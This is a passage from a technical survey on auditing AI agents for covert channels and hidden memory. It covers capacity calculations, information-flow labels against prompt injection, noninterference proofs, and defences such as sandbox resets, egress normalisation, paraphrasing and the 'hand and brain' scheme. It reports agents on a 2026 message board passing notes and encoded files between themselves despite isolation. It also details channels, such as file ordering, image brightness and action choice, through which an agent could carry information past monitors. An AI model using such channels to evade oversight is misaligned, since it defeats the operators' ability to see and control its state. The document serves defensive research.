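These tools analyze the form of each statement but not the conditions under which it runs. In Secure Xenix, for example, a tool would flag a flow through a message queue even though the program checks the user's access rights first.

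A flow can also be possible in the code but unusable in practice. The UNIX commands for reading and writing a file call the same internal function with different settings. An analysis of that function lists the flows for both settings, but the read command can never trigger flows that require the write setting.

Better tools can remove many of these errors, though probably not all. To find timing channels, He and Gligor's method must determine whether two pieces of code do the same thing, which no program can decide in every case. They therefore assume that the two branches of a condition always differ, so the method reports some channels that don't exist but avoids dismissing real ones.

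Their method misses channels that depend on the hardware, because the same code may run on machines with different processors and disks. Thorough analysis also takes a lot of work. Gligor reports that searching Secure Xenix by hand, using a method that considered what the code meant, took two programmer-years.

### Labels for agents

Developers have revived information-flow control to protect agents from prompt injection, an attack in which outsiders plant instructions in material that the agent reads. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, model each tool as a function that reads and changes a shared store of data:

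f : D × text → D × text

D is the set of possible states of the store. Each piece of data has a label for its secrecy and trustworthiness, and a policy checks the labels before an action goes ahead.

The model is the weak point because no source code shows which of its inputs affected a given sentence, so the default is to label its output with the combined labels of everything in its context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls this a conservative over-approximation and warns that the context's label can quickly become too restrictive. If the invoice agent has read 400 invoices and writes a note about one, the note inherits the restrictions on all 400. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of build-up "label creep", and it can make an agent unusable. The false flows in SCOMP are much the same problem.

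Costa and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping some tool results in variables that the planning model doesn't see. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) extends the idea to agents that keep state between requests. In its example, the agent fetches an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number on Monday, and on Tuesday the user tells it to pay yesterday's invoice. SPA stores Monday's result with its label. On Tuesday the planner sees only a description of the result and must produce a complete plan before any tool runs. The system then checks the plan against the labels and rejects it if, for example, it would use an untrusted account number for a payment.

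In tests over several requests, one type of attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against SPA with its label checks switched on. But the checks cut SPA's success on ordinary tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many legitimate jobs, such as paying an invoice, involve acting on data from outside.

Labels that stay with stored data would help an auditor trace where the data came from. They won't necessarily reveal an agent's own hidden memory, because the systems that use them guard against outsiders and track only the flows they represent. Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures that arise independently of information flow, as well as side channels below the software they trust. PACE can check whether a protected value has reappeared in one of several standard encodings, but Li and colleagues say this check misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces. Nothing about Folder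 B resembles the text of an invoice, so this kind of check would have nothing to match.

### Proofs that nothing gets through

A noninterference proof aims for a much stronger result, which is that no sequence of actions lets one party influence another against the policy. Since nobody can try every sequence, the proofs usually rely on what Goguen and Meseguer called an unwinding theorem, which reduces the task to single steps. The analyst groups together all the states of the machine that look the same to the receiver and then shows three things:

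1. The receiver gets the same output from any two states that look the same to it.
2. Any action taken in two such states leads to two states that also look the same to it.
3. No action by a party that must not interfere changes how the state looks to the receiver.

Monday's sorting script breaks the third rule as soon as it moves a file that Tuesday's session can list, so the proof would fail before Tuesday's session had read anything. The test is therefore stricter than the three-step definition of memory, which requires a read.

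*seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presents such a proof for the 8,830 lines of C code in a very small operating-system kernel, also called seL4. The proof assumes that every program running on the kernel is malicious and that the attacker knows the whole system's code and configuration. A computer checked the proof, which builds on an earlier proof that the kernel meets its specification. The earlier proof took about 25 person-years.

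The later work found no leak that required changing the kernel's code, but it identified features that operators must disable between partitions, the isolated sections into which seL4 divides a machine. Some of these features were not obvious, such as deletions whose effects another partition could observe.

The proof assumes that the hardware, compiler, assembly code and start-up code are correct. It covers storage channels but not fine-grained timing, and Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware.

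For an agent, the position of the boundary matters more. seL4 controls what passes between partitions, and a whole Linux system can run inside one partition. If two sessions share that Linux system, the agent can leave files for itself without violating the theorem. If each session had its own partition and no flow were permitted between them, the proof would rule out storage channels through the kernel, but the agent could no longer keep legitimate notes from one session to the next.

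Gligor considers noninterference analysis best suited to showing that programs are isolated, and less suited to components with many shared variables. An agent's sessions deliberately share nearly everything in their sandbox. Millen adds that the result depends on how the analyst defines each party's view of the machine, and that a poor definition brings back the false channels. Still, noninterference gives the auditor a clear statement of what to test, and a proof for the layer beneath the sandbox would rule out many paths between sandboxes.

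### Whether the list can be complete

Lampson thought that an operating system had a surprisingly large but finite number of channels, and he doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify all of them in even a moderately complex system. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that learned agents generally have no complete specification of their behaviour, so removing every covert channel is infeasible in practice.

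An agent can also change the system while the auditor is studying it. The invoice matrix has 6 resources and 8 operations, or 48 cells. If the agent installs a database with one operation to save records and another to search them, the matrix grows to 7 by 10, or 70 cells. The auditor must then repeat the transitive step for the old rows too, because a new program might carry information between them.

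A developer can keep the list short by restricting what the agent can do. SPA's plans use only six kinds of step, and nothing that happens during a run can add another. Li and colleagues' system treats an operation it has no description for as unknown, and as unsafe if it may be irreversible. A memory auditor would want to extend that caution to anything that lasts, since even an easily deleted note works as memory until somebody deletes it. But many agents are useful largely because they can write and install programs that nobody planned for.

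It may be easier to list the places where data can survive than all the ways of using them. If the sandbox's disk is the only thing that lasts overnight, a single row for the whole disk covers a newly installed database, even if the auditor doesn't know about it. Similarly, Lampson's rule is that anything a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. Software that the agent installs should therefore run under the same limits as the agent.

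A list of possible storage channels can be complete for a sandbox if the operator controls everything that persists after a session ends, but it would show only where an agent's hidden memory might be.

Services outside the sandbox are harder to list. An operator can record which services the network lets the agent reach, but each has its own operations and stores, such as Artifactory's cache, and some forward requests to other services.

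## How much information environment state can hold

After listing the places where an agent's memory might sit, an auditor needs to estimate how much each could hold. Analysts of multilevel systems usually measured capacity in bits per second, because they worried about a Trojan horse that would leak data for as long as it ran. For an agent that stores information and reads it later, an auditor needs two figures. The stock is the amount a store can hold until something reads it, and the rate is how fast the agent can refill it. A store with a small stock can still pass on a lot of information in a day if the agent reads and rewrites it every minute.

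### Counting the states of a store

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured stored information by counting possible states. A switch with two stable positions stores one bit. N such switches have 2ᴺ possible states and store N bits. In general, a store with M states that a reader can tell apart holds at most log₂ M bits.

Suppose an agent's Monday session can leave 20 folders in any order, and Tuesday's listing shows that order. There are 20! possible orders, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so the order can hold at most log₂(20!) ≈ 61 bits. This limit applies however the agent uses the order, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what the order means to calculate it.

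The same count works for other stores in the invoice sandbox. The sizes here are made up.

| Store | What can vary | Most it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Folders A and B | Which folder each of 400 invoices is in | 400 bits |
| Folders A and B, when the monitor knows that B holds 20 invoices | Which 20 they are | 111 bits |
| Order of 20 folders | Any order | 61 bits |
| Order of 400 files | Any order | 2,886 bits |
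| One file name | 40 characters, each one of 64 | 240 bits |
| The whole disk | 10 gigabytes | 80 billion bits |

The second row matters most for hidden memory. A monitor's record of how many invoices are in B rules out most of the possible arrangements, and only the choice among the rest can carry information missing from that record. The auditor should therefore count only the states consistent with the monitor's records.

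The limits for different stores can be added together only if the stores can vary independently. A listing usually takes its order from the folders' names or dates, so an auditor who counts 61 bits for the order and then every bit in the dates may count the same information twice.

Even a small amount of stored information can be useful. In the Hangman experiment, the private text that kept the model's answers consistent was typically under 100 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 100 tokens hold at most about 1,660 bits, which is less than an agent could store by arranging 400 files in a particular order.

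The limit on how much information the disk can hold is too large to be reassuring. Calculating a limit is most useful for the small stores that remain after the monitor covers the large ones.

### Images

An image's size limits how much information it can hold. If the spending chart is 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, it holds at most 14.4 million bits. Saving it may lose some detail. If pixels keep only 16 distinguishable levels each of red, green and blue, the limit falls to 12 bits per pixel, or 7.2 million bits.

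The size of the saved file may set an even lower limit. A file of 50,000 bytes contains 400,000 bits, so the picture in it cannot hold more than that, whatever its dimensions. If the harness shrinks the picture before the model sees it, the auditor should also calculate a limit for the smaller version, then use the lowest of these limits.

The model can probably read far less from an ordinary chart. If the chart has 30 bars and the model can judge each bar's height to one of 100 levels, the bars give it at most 30 × log₂ 100 ≈ 199 bits. This estimate covers only reading bar heights by eye, and an agent can extract more from the image by running a program that examines every pixel.

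### From stock to rate

If each day's session can re-sort all 400 invoices and the next day's session reads the result, the folders carry 400 bits a day, or about 0.005 bits per second. Shannon does the same kind of calculation for a teletype with 32 symbols of equal length. Each symbol represents 5 bits, so at 10 symbols per second the machine can send 50 bits per second.

It takes more work when some symbols last longer than others. Shannon defined the capacity of a noiseless channel, in which every symbol arrives as sent, by

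C = lim log₂ N(T) / T as T grows without limit

where N(T) is the number of different messages that last exactly T units of time. Suppose there are two symbols, one lasting 1 unit and the other 2. Every message of length T ends in one or the other, so

N(T) = N(T − 1) + N(T − 2)

There are 89 messages of length 10, which gives 0.65 bits per unit, and 10,946 messages of length 20, which gives 0.67. For long messages, each extra unit of time multiplies the number of messages by x, the solution of

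x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1

The solution is about 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per unit. A sender who uses both symbols equally often sends only 1 bit per 1.5 units, or 0.67 bits per unit. To reach capacity, the sender must use the short symbol about 62% of the time.

Millen applied this method to covert channels, and Gligor works through two examples from Secure Xenix. One is the UNIX directory channel, in which a failed deletion shows that the directory is not empty. The time needed to send a signal depends on the signal before it, because the sender has to act only if the directory must change. That gives four durations. Let a and d be the times when the directory stays empty or stays full, and b and c the times when it changes. Then the capacity is log₂ x, where x is the largest solution of

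(1 − x⁻ᵃ)(1 − x⁻ᵈ) = x⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾

A simpler estimate, by Tsai and Gligor, uses average times:

B(0) = b / (Tᵣ + Tₛ + 2T꜀ₛ)

- B(0) is the rate when no other program interferes.
- b is an encoding factor, normally 1. It is not the duration b in Millen's equation.
- Tᵣ is the average time the receiver takes to read the signal and prepare for the next one.
- Tₛ is the average time the sender takes to set the signal.
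- T꜀ₛ is the time the computer takes to switch between the two programs. It counts twice because control passes to the receiver and back.

For the directory, the three times are 1,730, 13 and 3 milliseconds, so each bit takes 1,749 milliseconds. Gligor's other example uses the system's table of file records. The sender fills the table or leaves room in it, and the receiver tries to open a file.

| Channel | Tsai–Gligor estimate | Millen's method |
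|---|---|---|
| File table | 47.28 bits per second | 47.63 bits per second |
| Directory deletion | 0.572 bits per second | 0.744 bits per second |

Gligor's guide prints 0.512 for the last figure, but this appears to be an error. Its solution for x, 1.00051598, corresponds to 0.744 bits per second, and a channel's maximum rate cannot be lower than the rate for one particular way of using it. The two methods differ more for the directory because a successful deletion takes under half a second and a failed one about three seconds. The simpler estimate assumes equal numbers of each, but a sender could achieve a higher rate by using successful deletions more often.

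For the invoice agent, the number of bits per second depends mostly on the wait between sessions. If nobody reads the folders until the next day, it hardly matters whether the sorting script takes two seconds or two minutes. Millen (1987) points out in *Covert Channel Capacity* that when a receiver looks only rarely, each look may yield many bits while the number of bits per second approaches zero.

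### Noise

Real channels are often noisy, so the receiver may get something different from what the sender sent. Millen illustrates this with a machine that has a single switch and three users, any of whom can flip the switch. User X is the sender, user Y reads the switch, and user Z flips it for unrelated reasons.

If Y knows what Z did, Y can allow for it and learn one bit from each reading. If Z is equally likely to have made an odd or an even number of flips and Y has no idea which, Y learns nothing about X. X still fails the test for noninterference, because a flip by X can change what Y sees. Between these extremes, the capacity per reading is

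C = 1 − H(q)

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

where q is the probability that the signal arrives reversed. When q is 11%, H(q) is about 0.5, so the channel carries only half a bit per use. Errors of 1% leave 0.92 bits, and errors of 50% leave none.

Noise reduces capacity only to the extent that the reader can't correct for it. An agent can store 400 bits by sorting 400 invoices between two folders. If an employee then moves each invoice to the other folder with a probability of 11%, the invoices can carry only about 200 bits. But if the files' dates show which ones the employee moved, the agent can undo the changes and recover all 400 bits.

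Gligor reports that other programs on a busy computer can reduce a covert channel's rate by up to about 75%. He still advises analysts to ignore this noise when they calculate the channel's maximum rate, because they can't count on those programs to be running.

### An estimate for the 2026 message board

The following calculations roughly estimate how much information passed through the directory names on the main message board in July 2026. They are illustrative because nobody has published the exact message lengths.

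METR identified 63,363 text messages from the period it studied and thought that a few thousand more were among the entries it could not classify, for a total of about 70,000 at most. The board was in use for about 121 hours of that period, which rounds up to 450,000 seconds. Most messages that METR prints in full are 50 to 250 characters long, so this estimate uses an average of 100.

The number of bits per character is the least certain part. A figure of 1.5 is close to common estimates for ordinary English, in which each letter is fairly easy to guess from the ones before it. The agents' abbreviations and task numbers were harder to guess. A character chosen freely from 64 possibilities carries 6 bits, which is a generous upper figure. The results are

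70,000 × 100 × 1.5 / 450,000 ≈ 23 bits per second

70,000 × 100 × 6 / 450,000 ≈ 93 bits per second

The agents also split 5,161 files into pieces and stored the pieces as 972,978 further names. The two pieces that METR prints each contain about 180 characters of encoded data. If that is typical, and each character carries 6 bits, the files add about 2,300 bits per second, or roughly 130 megabytes in total.

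Some of that data never arrived in usable form. Over the board's whole life, 59% of the file pieces belonged to files that METR could decode. Counting only those pieces would reduce the figure to about 1,400 bits per second. The agents may have been able to use some of the rest, and some files may have been copies of public software that contained little new information.

These figures measure how much the agents wrote, not the service's capacity. They are averages over five days, and the agents did not read everything the others wrote.

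### The Orange Book thresholds

The Orange Book, the US criteria for secure computers, includes a chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which sets three thresholds:

- A rate above 100 bits per second is high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it did not seem right to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could display it.
- A maximum rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings. Such slow channels are often deeply built into a system, and reducing them further can be very expensive.
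- Where possible, administrators should be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

A channel that carries half a bit per second is acceptable in most settings, but administrators should still be able to see when someone uses it.

| Case | Bits per second | Orange Book rating |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice folders, re-sorted once a day | 0.005 | Acceptable, no audit needed |
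| Directory deletion in Secure Xenix | 0.74 | Acceptable, should be auditable |
| File table in Secure Xenix | 48 | Above the acceptable rate, but not high |
| Message board, text messages only | 23 to 93 | Above the acceptable rate, but not high |
| Message board with files | About 2,400 | High |

The invoice folders fall well below the audit threshold, even though they could carry a yes-or-no answer about each of the 400 invoices to Tuesday's session. Their rate is low only because the sessions are a day apart. If the sessions were an hour apart, the rate would be 0.11 bits per second, just above the threshold, but the folders would carry the same information.

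The thresholds can also fail when many agents share a store. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, so the text messages averaged between 0.02 and 0.08 bits per second for each agent. An auditor applying the audit threshold to each agent separately would have found nothing to flag in those averages. Gligor says the bandwidths of channels used in parallel can be added, though the Orange Book doesn't require this. Auditors of AI agents should add them, because agents can combine many small contributions.

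Even at the acceptable rate of 1 bit per second, a channel carries 86,400 bits (10,800 bytes) a day, enough for several pages of notes.

There is still a good case for measuring rates. A contributor to the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) complains that researchers often treat even a fraction of a bit as too much. The contributor argues that, in practice, people want to know whether someone can set up a channel that works repeatedly and yields a large or unlimited amount of information. The amount matters for agents too, because those on the message board shared software and long research notes, which they could not have passed through the order of 20 folders. A limit of 400 bits, or 50 bytes, would prevent agents from leaving a working copy of almost any useful program.

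Capacity therefore helps an auditor decide which stores to deal with first and rule out large transfers. But the Orange Book's 1 bit per second is a poor threshold for agents. It came from a judgement about the effort of fixing slow channels and the harm they did in systems that held classified data. An agent that only has to remember one fact overnight can use a much slower channel.

### The small message criterion

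Capacity describes what happens in the long run, so a channel can have no capacity at all and still leak. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give an example in which the first bit takes 1 tick of the clock to send, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity is

C = lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows without limit

In one example, a channel with zero capacity still delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error. In another, the capacity is also zero, but the channel sends 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and carries only noise after that.

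A sandbox resembles the 100-bit channel if Monday's session leaves data in it, Tuesday's session reads the data, and the operator deletes the sandbox on Tuesday night. Gligor uses the term "transient" for channels that transfer a fixed amount of data and then disappear. He says capacity calculations normally don't apply to them, but analysts should take them seriously if they can leak a large volume. When the channel connects an agent's sessions, even a small volume may be enough to take seriously.

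Moskowitz and Kang propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It sets out what a system's owners will tolerate in terms of three quantities:

- n, the length of the message in bits
- τ, the time it takes to send
- ρ, the fidelity with which it arrives, as a percentage

They do not recommend particular values but suggest that owners tighten the criterion for more sensitive information. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes fixed-source systems, which are compromised if a channel can carry a small, fixed amount of information, from continuous-source systems, which are compromised only if the channel can sustain a high enough rate. Overnight memory can fall into either group. One remembered fact may settle a payment, while a long research project may need a steady supply of notes.

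An auditor could choose n for the invoice agent by first considering what the agent could do with a given number of bits. Suppose Monday's session is used to signal one of the 400 invoices, each equally likely, to Tuesday's session, which has no other clue. If the store has M distinguishable states, Tuesday's session can pick the right invoice with probability at most M/400.

| Bits in the store | Distinguishable states | Best chance of picking the right invoice |
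|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 4% |
| 8 | 256 | 64% |
| 9 | 512 | 100% |

A limit of 4 bits would therefore prevent this message most of the time, but a limit of 9 bits would not prevent it at all. The time τ can be as long as the overnight gap between sessions. Fidelity matters more than τ. Even 8 bits is too many if the owners would worry about a hint that is right half the time.

But by the same calculation, no limit above zero is safe for every purpose. A single stored bit can answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to pay a particular invoice or whether yesterday's session set off an alarm. An 11% error rate halves the capacity of that bit, but the agent still gets the right answer 89% of the time, which could be enough to change whether it makes a £50,000 payment.

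Short messages can also mean more to an agent than their length suggests. Shannon left meaning out of his theory and treated a message as a choice from a set of possible messages. Two sessions of the same model may generate much the same set. If both would generate the same 1,024 ways to continue a task, one session needs only 10 bits to specify one of them to the next. This shared context may explain why such short notes worked on the message board, where the first message had only 47 characters.

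### What a model can write and recover

A store's capacity is the most information that any writer and reader could pass through it. A particular agent may pass much less, because it has to write the information correctly, keep it intact and find it again.

A model's context window limits how much stored text it can read at once. With a context of 200,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 3.3 million bits, compared with the 80 billion on the example disk. By 9 July, one agent on the message board was complaining that the top-level listing had reached 14 megabytes, which is about 3.5 million tokens at four characters per token. But agents can search a store or read it in parts, and a script can use the whole disk without any of it passing through the model's context.

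An agent's attempt to write information can also fail. METR built a second collection of about 110,000 messages from the agents' transcripts and suspected that many of the extra messages never reached the board, for example because the names were too long. Even when the information survives, the agent may not use it, as happened with the variables left over from interrupted Python sessions.

An auditor can measure how much an agent carries over by giving it 100 random yes-or-no facts in one session, letting it use only the store in question, clearing its context, and asking for the facts in the next session. If the agent gets 89 right and the errors show no pattern, it passed about half a bit per fact through the store, or roughly 50 bits in total. The total is lower than 89 because an agent that passed nothing and guessed at random would still get about 50 right.

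A memory test gives evidence of the minimum amount of information an agent can keep in a store. The agent might do better on a task that matters more to it, with a different prompt or after further training, and it might do badly on the test on purpose. Counting the store's possible states gives the maximum. An auditor needs the maximum to argue that a store is harmless, because an agent that fails a memory test may still be able to use the store. A successful test is better evidence that a store is a problem than a large theoretical capacity that no agent has ever used.

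## Removing, limiting and auditing the channels

Analysts of multilevel systems had three ways to handle a known covert channel. They could remove it, usually by giving each party its own copy of whatever the two had shared, reduce its capacity, or leave it open and audit it in the hope of deterring its use. The Orange Book's guideline combines all three. As Gligor summarises it, developers should remove channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, slow the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less, and audit any that still exceed 0.1 bits per second.

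Developers of AI agents have the same options, but an agent's useful notes and its hidden memory can be in the same files, so measures that stop one tend to stop the other.

### Separating the sessions

If a high-level program and a low-level one each have a fixed area of memory, neither can signal to the other by using up the space. But this can waste memory, since one area may sit idle while the other is full. According to Gligor, UNIX System V can give each security level its own set of names for the objects through which programs exchange messages, without running much slower. Letting users delete directories that still contain files would close the directory channel in UNIX, but it would break existing programs that rely on those deletions failing.

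The equivalent for an agent is a fresh environment for every run. The operator deletes Monday's sandbox and builds a new one for Tuesday, copying the invoices from a master that Monday's session couldn't change. The notes file, folders A and B, the chart and any running interpreter all disappear together, so nobody has to work out which of them carried information.

The agent also loses its place. If Tuesday's session starts again from the first invoice, the agent may never finish a two-day job. If the operator instead gives each session half of the pile, the agent can't compare invoices across the halves. If a supplier has billed twice and the operator divides the 400 invoices at random, the chance that the two bills end up in different halves is 200/399, or about 50%. The agent would therefore miss about half of the double billing it could otherwise find. Dividing the pile by supplier would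 solve this problem, but only because the operator knows in advance which invoices belong together.

A comment that an agent leaves in an accounting system on Monday is still there when a later session starts in a fresh sandbox. Giving each session its own credentials lets the operator tell which session wrote the comment, but later sessions can still read it unless the system hides earlier comments from new logins. If it does, the agent may not learn that a supplier has already agreed to a refund.

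A package repository can act as hidden memory even when agents can't upload to it, because installing a package changes the repository's cache. To prevent this, the operator can load a fixed set of packages before the run and stop the repository from caching more. The agent then can't install a package it needs if the operator didn't anticipate it.

A shared cache is efficient because one agent can reuse what another has downloaded, but that reuse also lets information pass between them. In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann compare four ways of sharing a resource. The table applies them to a package cache where a cached package installs in two seconds and an uncached one takes forty.

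| Method | Package cache | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic: shares follow demand | All runs use one cache | Fast, but one run can detect another's downloads |
| Static: each party has a fixed share | Each run has its own cache | No channel, but each run downloads everything again |
| Delayed: everyone waits as long as if the resource were busy | All runs use one cache, but every installation takes forty seconds and looks the same | No channel and fewer downloads, but no time saved |
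| Manual: people set the shares using outside information | Staff preload packages for the planned work, without looking at agents' requests | No channel and fast, but some packages may be missing |

### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI's first repair only partly separated its agents. OpenAI removed the shared login in early July. It also blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted the types of request agents could make to it. Three early attempts to reach outside web addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but the repair did not prevent the second message board.

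After the break-in, OpenAI started a broader redesign. High-risk or untrusted model code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one across the wider cluster, limit what that code can reach. High-risk workloads must not have internet access, even through another service, except to a cached service that particular jobs need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

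The change to supporting services matters most for memory, because the agents left their notes in a service they had permission to use. OpenAI says this change is meant to keep such services from becoming a less protected route out of the sandbox. It does not say whether each run gets its own copy of a service, or whether agents can still write where other agents can read. The same questions apply to the cached internet service. OpenAI says it is testing its research environments with its own models, but it has not reported results on whether agents can still leave one another notes.

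### Blocking files on the way back to the model

A developer can stop files from re-entering a model's context without deleting them. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied harmful instructions that spread between agents as text. An agent reads an attacker's message and saves part of it in a file. The agent's software later loads that file into a new context, and the agent then passes the instructions on to other agents.

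Their defence, RTW-A, labels a file as tainted if it came from outside or if a model wrote it after reading untrusted material. It then applies a rule at the moment when the file would reach the model:

tainted file + read by the model + permission for high-risk actions → deny

High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and changing what later sessions load. An ordinary program may still read a tainted file and give the model only a limited result, such as an error code. Three further measures are locking important configuration files, checking the format of anything entering trusted memory, and removing high-risk permissions after a model has had to read outside material.

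Zha and Wang prove that these rules stop such a worm from spreading, assuming that the system intercepts every relevant read and never loses track of a label. They attacked three agent frameworks and tested the defence on one. The defence blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated on that framework, and they report that agents continued their ordinary work. They don't say how many ordinary tasks they tried, and they are withholding figures for the slowdown until the frameworks' developers have dealt with the vulnerabilities.

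The defence might restrict the invoice agent more. Invoices come from outside the company, so everything Monday's session writes after opening the first one is tainted. Tuesday's session could read Monday's notes only if it had no permission to send messages or run commands. The definition of a read also covers only a file's contents, so a developer would have to treat each directory as a file to cover folder names. A note is not tainted if the agent that wrote it had read only trusted material, however much the note influences the next session.

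The exception for limited results suggests a safer way to let the invoice agent keep its place. Suppose the sessions check invoices in a fixed order, and a trusted program gives Tuesday's session only the number of invoices that Monday's session finished. That number has 401 possible values, so it holds at most about 8.6 bits, compared with 400 bits for a record of whether the agent checked each invoice. It could still be used to identify a single invoice. But if the program takes the number from the monitor's records, the agent can resume its work without receiving any information that the monitor lacks.

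### Noise and delay

When sharing has to continue, developers can make the channel less reliable or slower. UNIX traditionally numbers new processes in sequence, so one program can signal another by starting a process or not. The receiving program starts one process before the signal and one after, then checks for a gap between their numbers. Gligor puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second in most systems. Assigning process numbers at random can reduce that rate to almost nothing, with a negligible effect on speed.

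"Fuzzy time" limits timing channels by randomising the relationship between real time and the time that programs can see. It slowed one VAX computer by only 5% to 6%. Developers can also delay error messages about full disks or tables. Programs rarely fill these up in normal use, so the delay mostly affects programs that fill them to send signals.

If the accounting system numbers comments in order, the agent can work out how many comments people added overnight. Random numbers would hide this. Fuzzy time is less useful for the package cache, because hiding the difference between two seconds and forty would require the clock to be wrong by tens of seconds, which could disrupt the agent's other programs.

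Delay barely limits overnight memory, because the sessions are already a day apart. To work, it would have to last until the information is no longer useful, for example by withholding Monday's notes until the company has paid the invoices. By then the notes couldn't help the agent with its legitimate work either.

### The one-way pump

A low-level program often has to send data up to a high-level one. If the high-level program doesn't acknowledge the messages, some may be lost without the sender noticing. If it does acknowledge them, it can signal to the low-level program by choosing when to reply. If it can wait either one or two units of time before each reply, it can send up to about 0.69 bits per unit, as in Shannon's example with symbols of those lengths. With more waiting times to choose from, the limit rises towards 1 bit per unit.

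In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) proposed placing a trusted buffer, the Pump, between the low-level and high-level programs. The Pump stores and acknowledges each message from the low-level program, then delivers it when the high-level program is ready. The low-level program usually receives only confirmation that its message reached the buffer. The high-level program can still affect the timing of acknowledgements by leaving messages uncollected until the buffer is full. To limit this, the Pump adds random delays to the acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz expected almost no loss of speed unless Trojan horses were trying to communicate.

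A drop box for the invoice agent's results could work similarly. The agent would submit each problem it found and always get the same reply, "received". An ordinary database might reply that it already had an entry for that supplier, which would reveal Monday's finding to Tuesday's session. The drop box would accept the duplicate, and a person would merge the two entries. But the agent could no longer read or correct its earlier entries.

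### Standardising names, images and messages

An operator can also remove the details that an agent is free to choose. A script could run overnight to put the invoices back in one folder, name each after its supplier and invoice number, and give every file the same date. This would remove the 400 bits in the choice of folder and any information in the files' order or dates. The company would also lose the agent's sorting. The script could sort the invoices by due date, which anyone can read from them, but not by whether they looked suspicious, because that was the agent's judgement.

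Limits on size and rate suit free text better. If each session could save only one 50-byte note, the agent could record where it stopped but not explain what looked wrong with a dozen suppliers, so the next session might have to repeat the investigation.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that applies such measures to everything an agent sends out. For text, it removes invisible characters, standardises spacing and the order of data fields, and replaces interchangeable words with a standard choice. It also limits how much suspicious data can go to each destination. For images, it reduces each colour to 64 levels and sorts batches by a value calculated from each file's contents, so the order carries no information beyond what is in the images.

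Metere tested the system with 15 programs that hid data in text, images, audio or the timing of messages. At full strength, the system reduced 14 of the channels to zero measured capacity. The remaining channel used an image's average brightness. Making all images equally bright would ruin them, so the system rounds brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves up to 3 bits per image. Three charts could carry 9 bits, enough to identify one invoice out of 400.

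By default the system is less strict. It immediately makes changes that remove nothing a reader would see, but only flags most other suspicious features until the operator has seen how often they occur in legitimate messages. In this mode the average reduction across the text channels was 60%. Four channels still worked perfectly, though the system flagged every attempt to use them. The strictest control on timing releases messages at fixed intervals, so users wait longer for replies.

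A measured capacity of zero means only that the test program's receiver could no longer recover its message, and the image may still have room for other data. With 64 levels per colour, each pixel holds 18 bits instead of 24, so the limit for the 1,000 by 600 pixel spending chart falls only from 14.4 to 10.8 million bits. The bars would also be as easy to read as before. Redrawing the chart from the company's spending data would be safer, because the agent couldn't choose the height of any bar.

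*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building similar limits into an operating system. An agent would declare its task in advance and receive only the operations it needed, with no general access to files and no way to start its own programs. To limit covert channels, the system would send requests in fixed time windows, pad outputs to standard sizes, force sensitive outputs into templates and limit their rate. The design is conceptual and the paper reports no tests, so it is unclear how much capacity the covert channels would retain. Zhao and colleagues accept that agents could still convey information by choosing whether to make a request, or which of several acceptable summaries to write.

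Under AgenticOS, the invoice agent couldn't run the sorting and drawing scripts it wrote for itself, but it could still fill in a template. If the agent has to mark each of the 400 invoices as fine or give one of four reasons for concern, the template can hold up to 400 × log₂ 5 ≈ 929 bits.

### Information in the agent's choices

One way to standardise prose is to have another model paraphrase it. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) reported that good paraphrasing could limit simple schemes for hiding data in text to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, a three-kilobyte note could still carry 9 bits, enough to identify one of the 400 invoices.

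Paraphrasing has a more basic limit. Let K be the information an auditor is worried about, M the meaning of the agent's note and T the paraphrased text. The paraphraser works only from the meaning, so

I(K; T) ≤ I(K; M)

Paraphrasing an agent's notes can remove information carried only by the original wording. But a faithful paraphrase, one from which a reader can recover the full meaning, keeps everything that the meaning conveys. If a note recommends starting with three particular suppliers, every faithful paraphrase will recommend the same three.

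Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this limit in *Hand and Brain*, presented at ICML in 2026. They use the term agentic steganography for a model hiding information in its choice of actions, such as which method it uses to solve a problem. They built four test systems. One was a synthetic model working on difficult mathematics problems, for which they could calculate the channel's capacity exactly. The other three were small language models trained to encode data in the perspective of a summary, the algorithm in a program or the narrative style of a story. In every case they could measure, paraphrasing failed to remove the information.

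Their own defence pairs a strong untrusted model, the "brain", with a small trusted model, the "hand", which must not have seen the hidden information. At each decision point, the hand writes the first few words of the next passage and the brain continues from there. Those words largely determine which approach the brain takes, so the brain can no longer use that choice to encode the hidden information.

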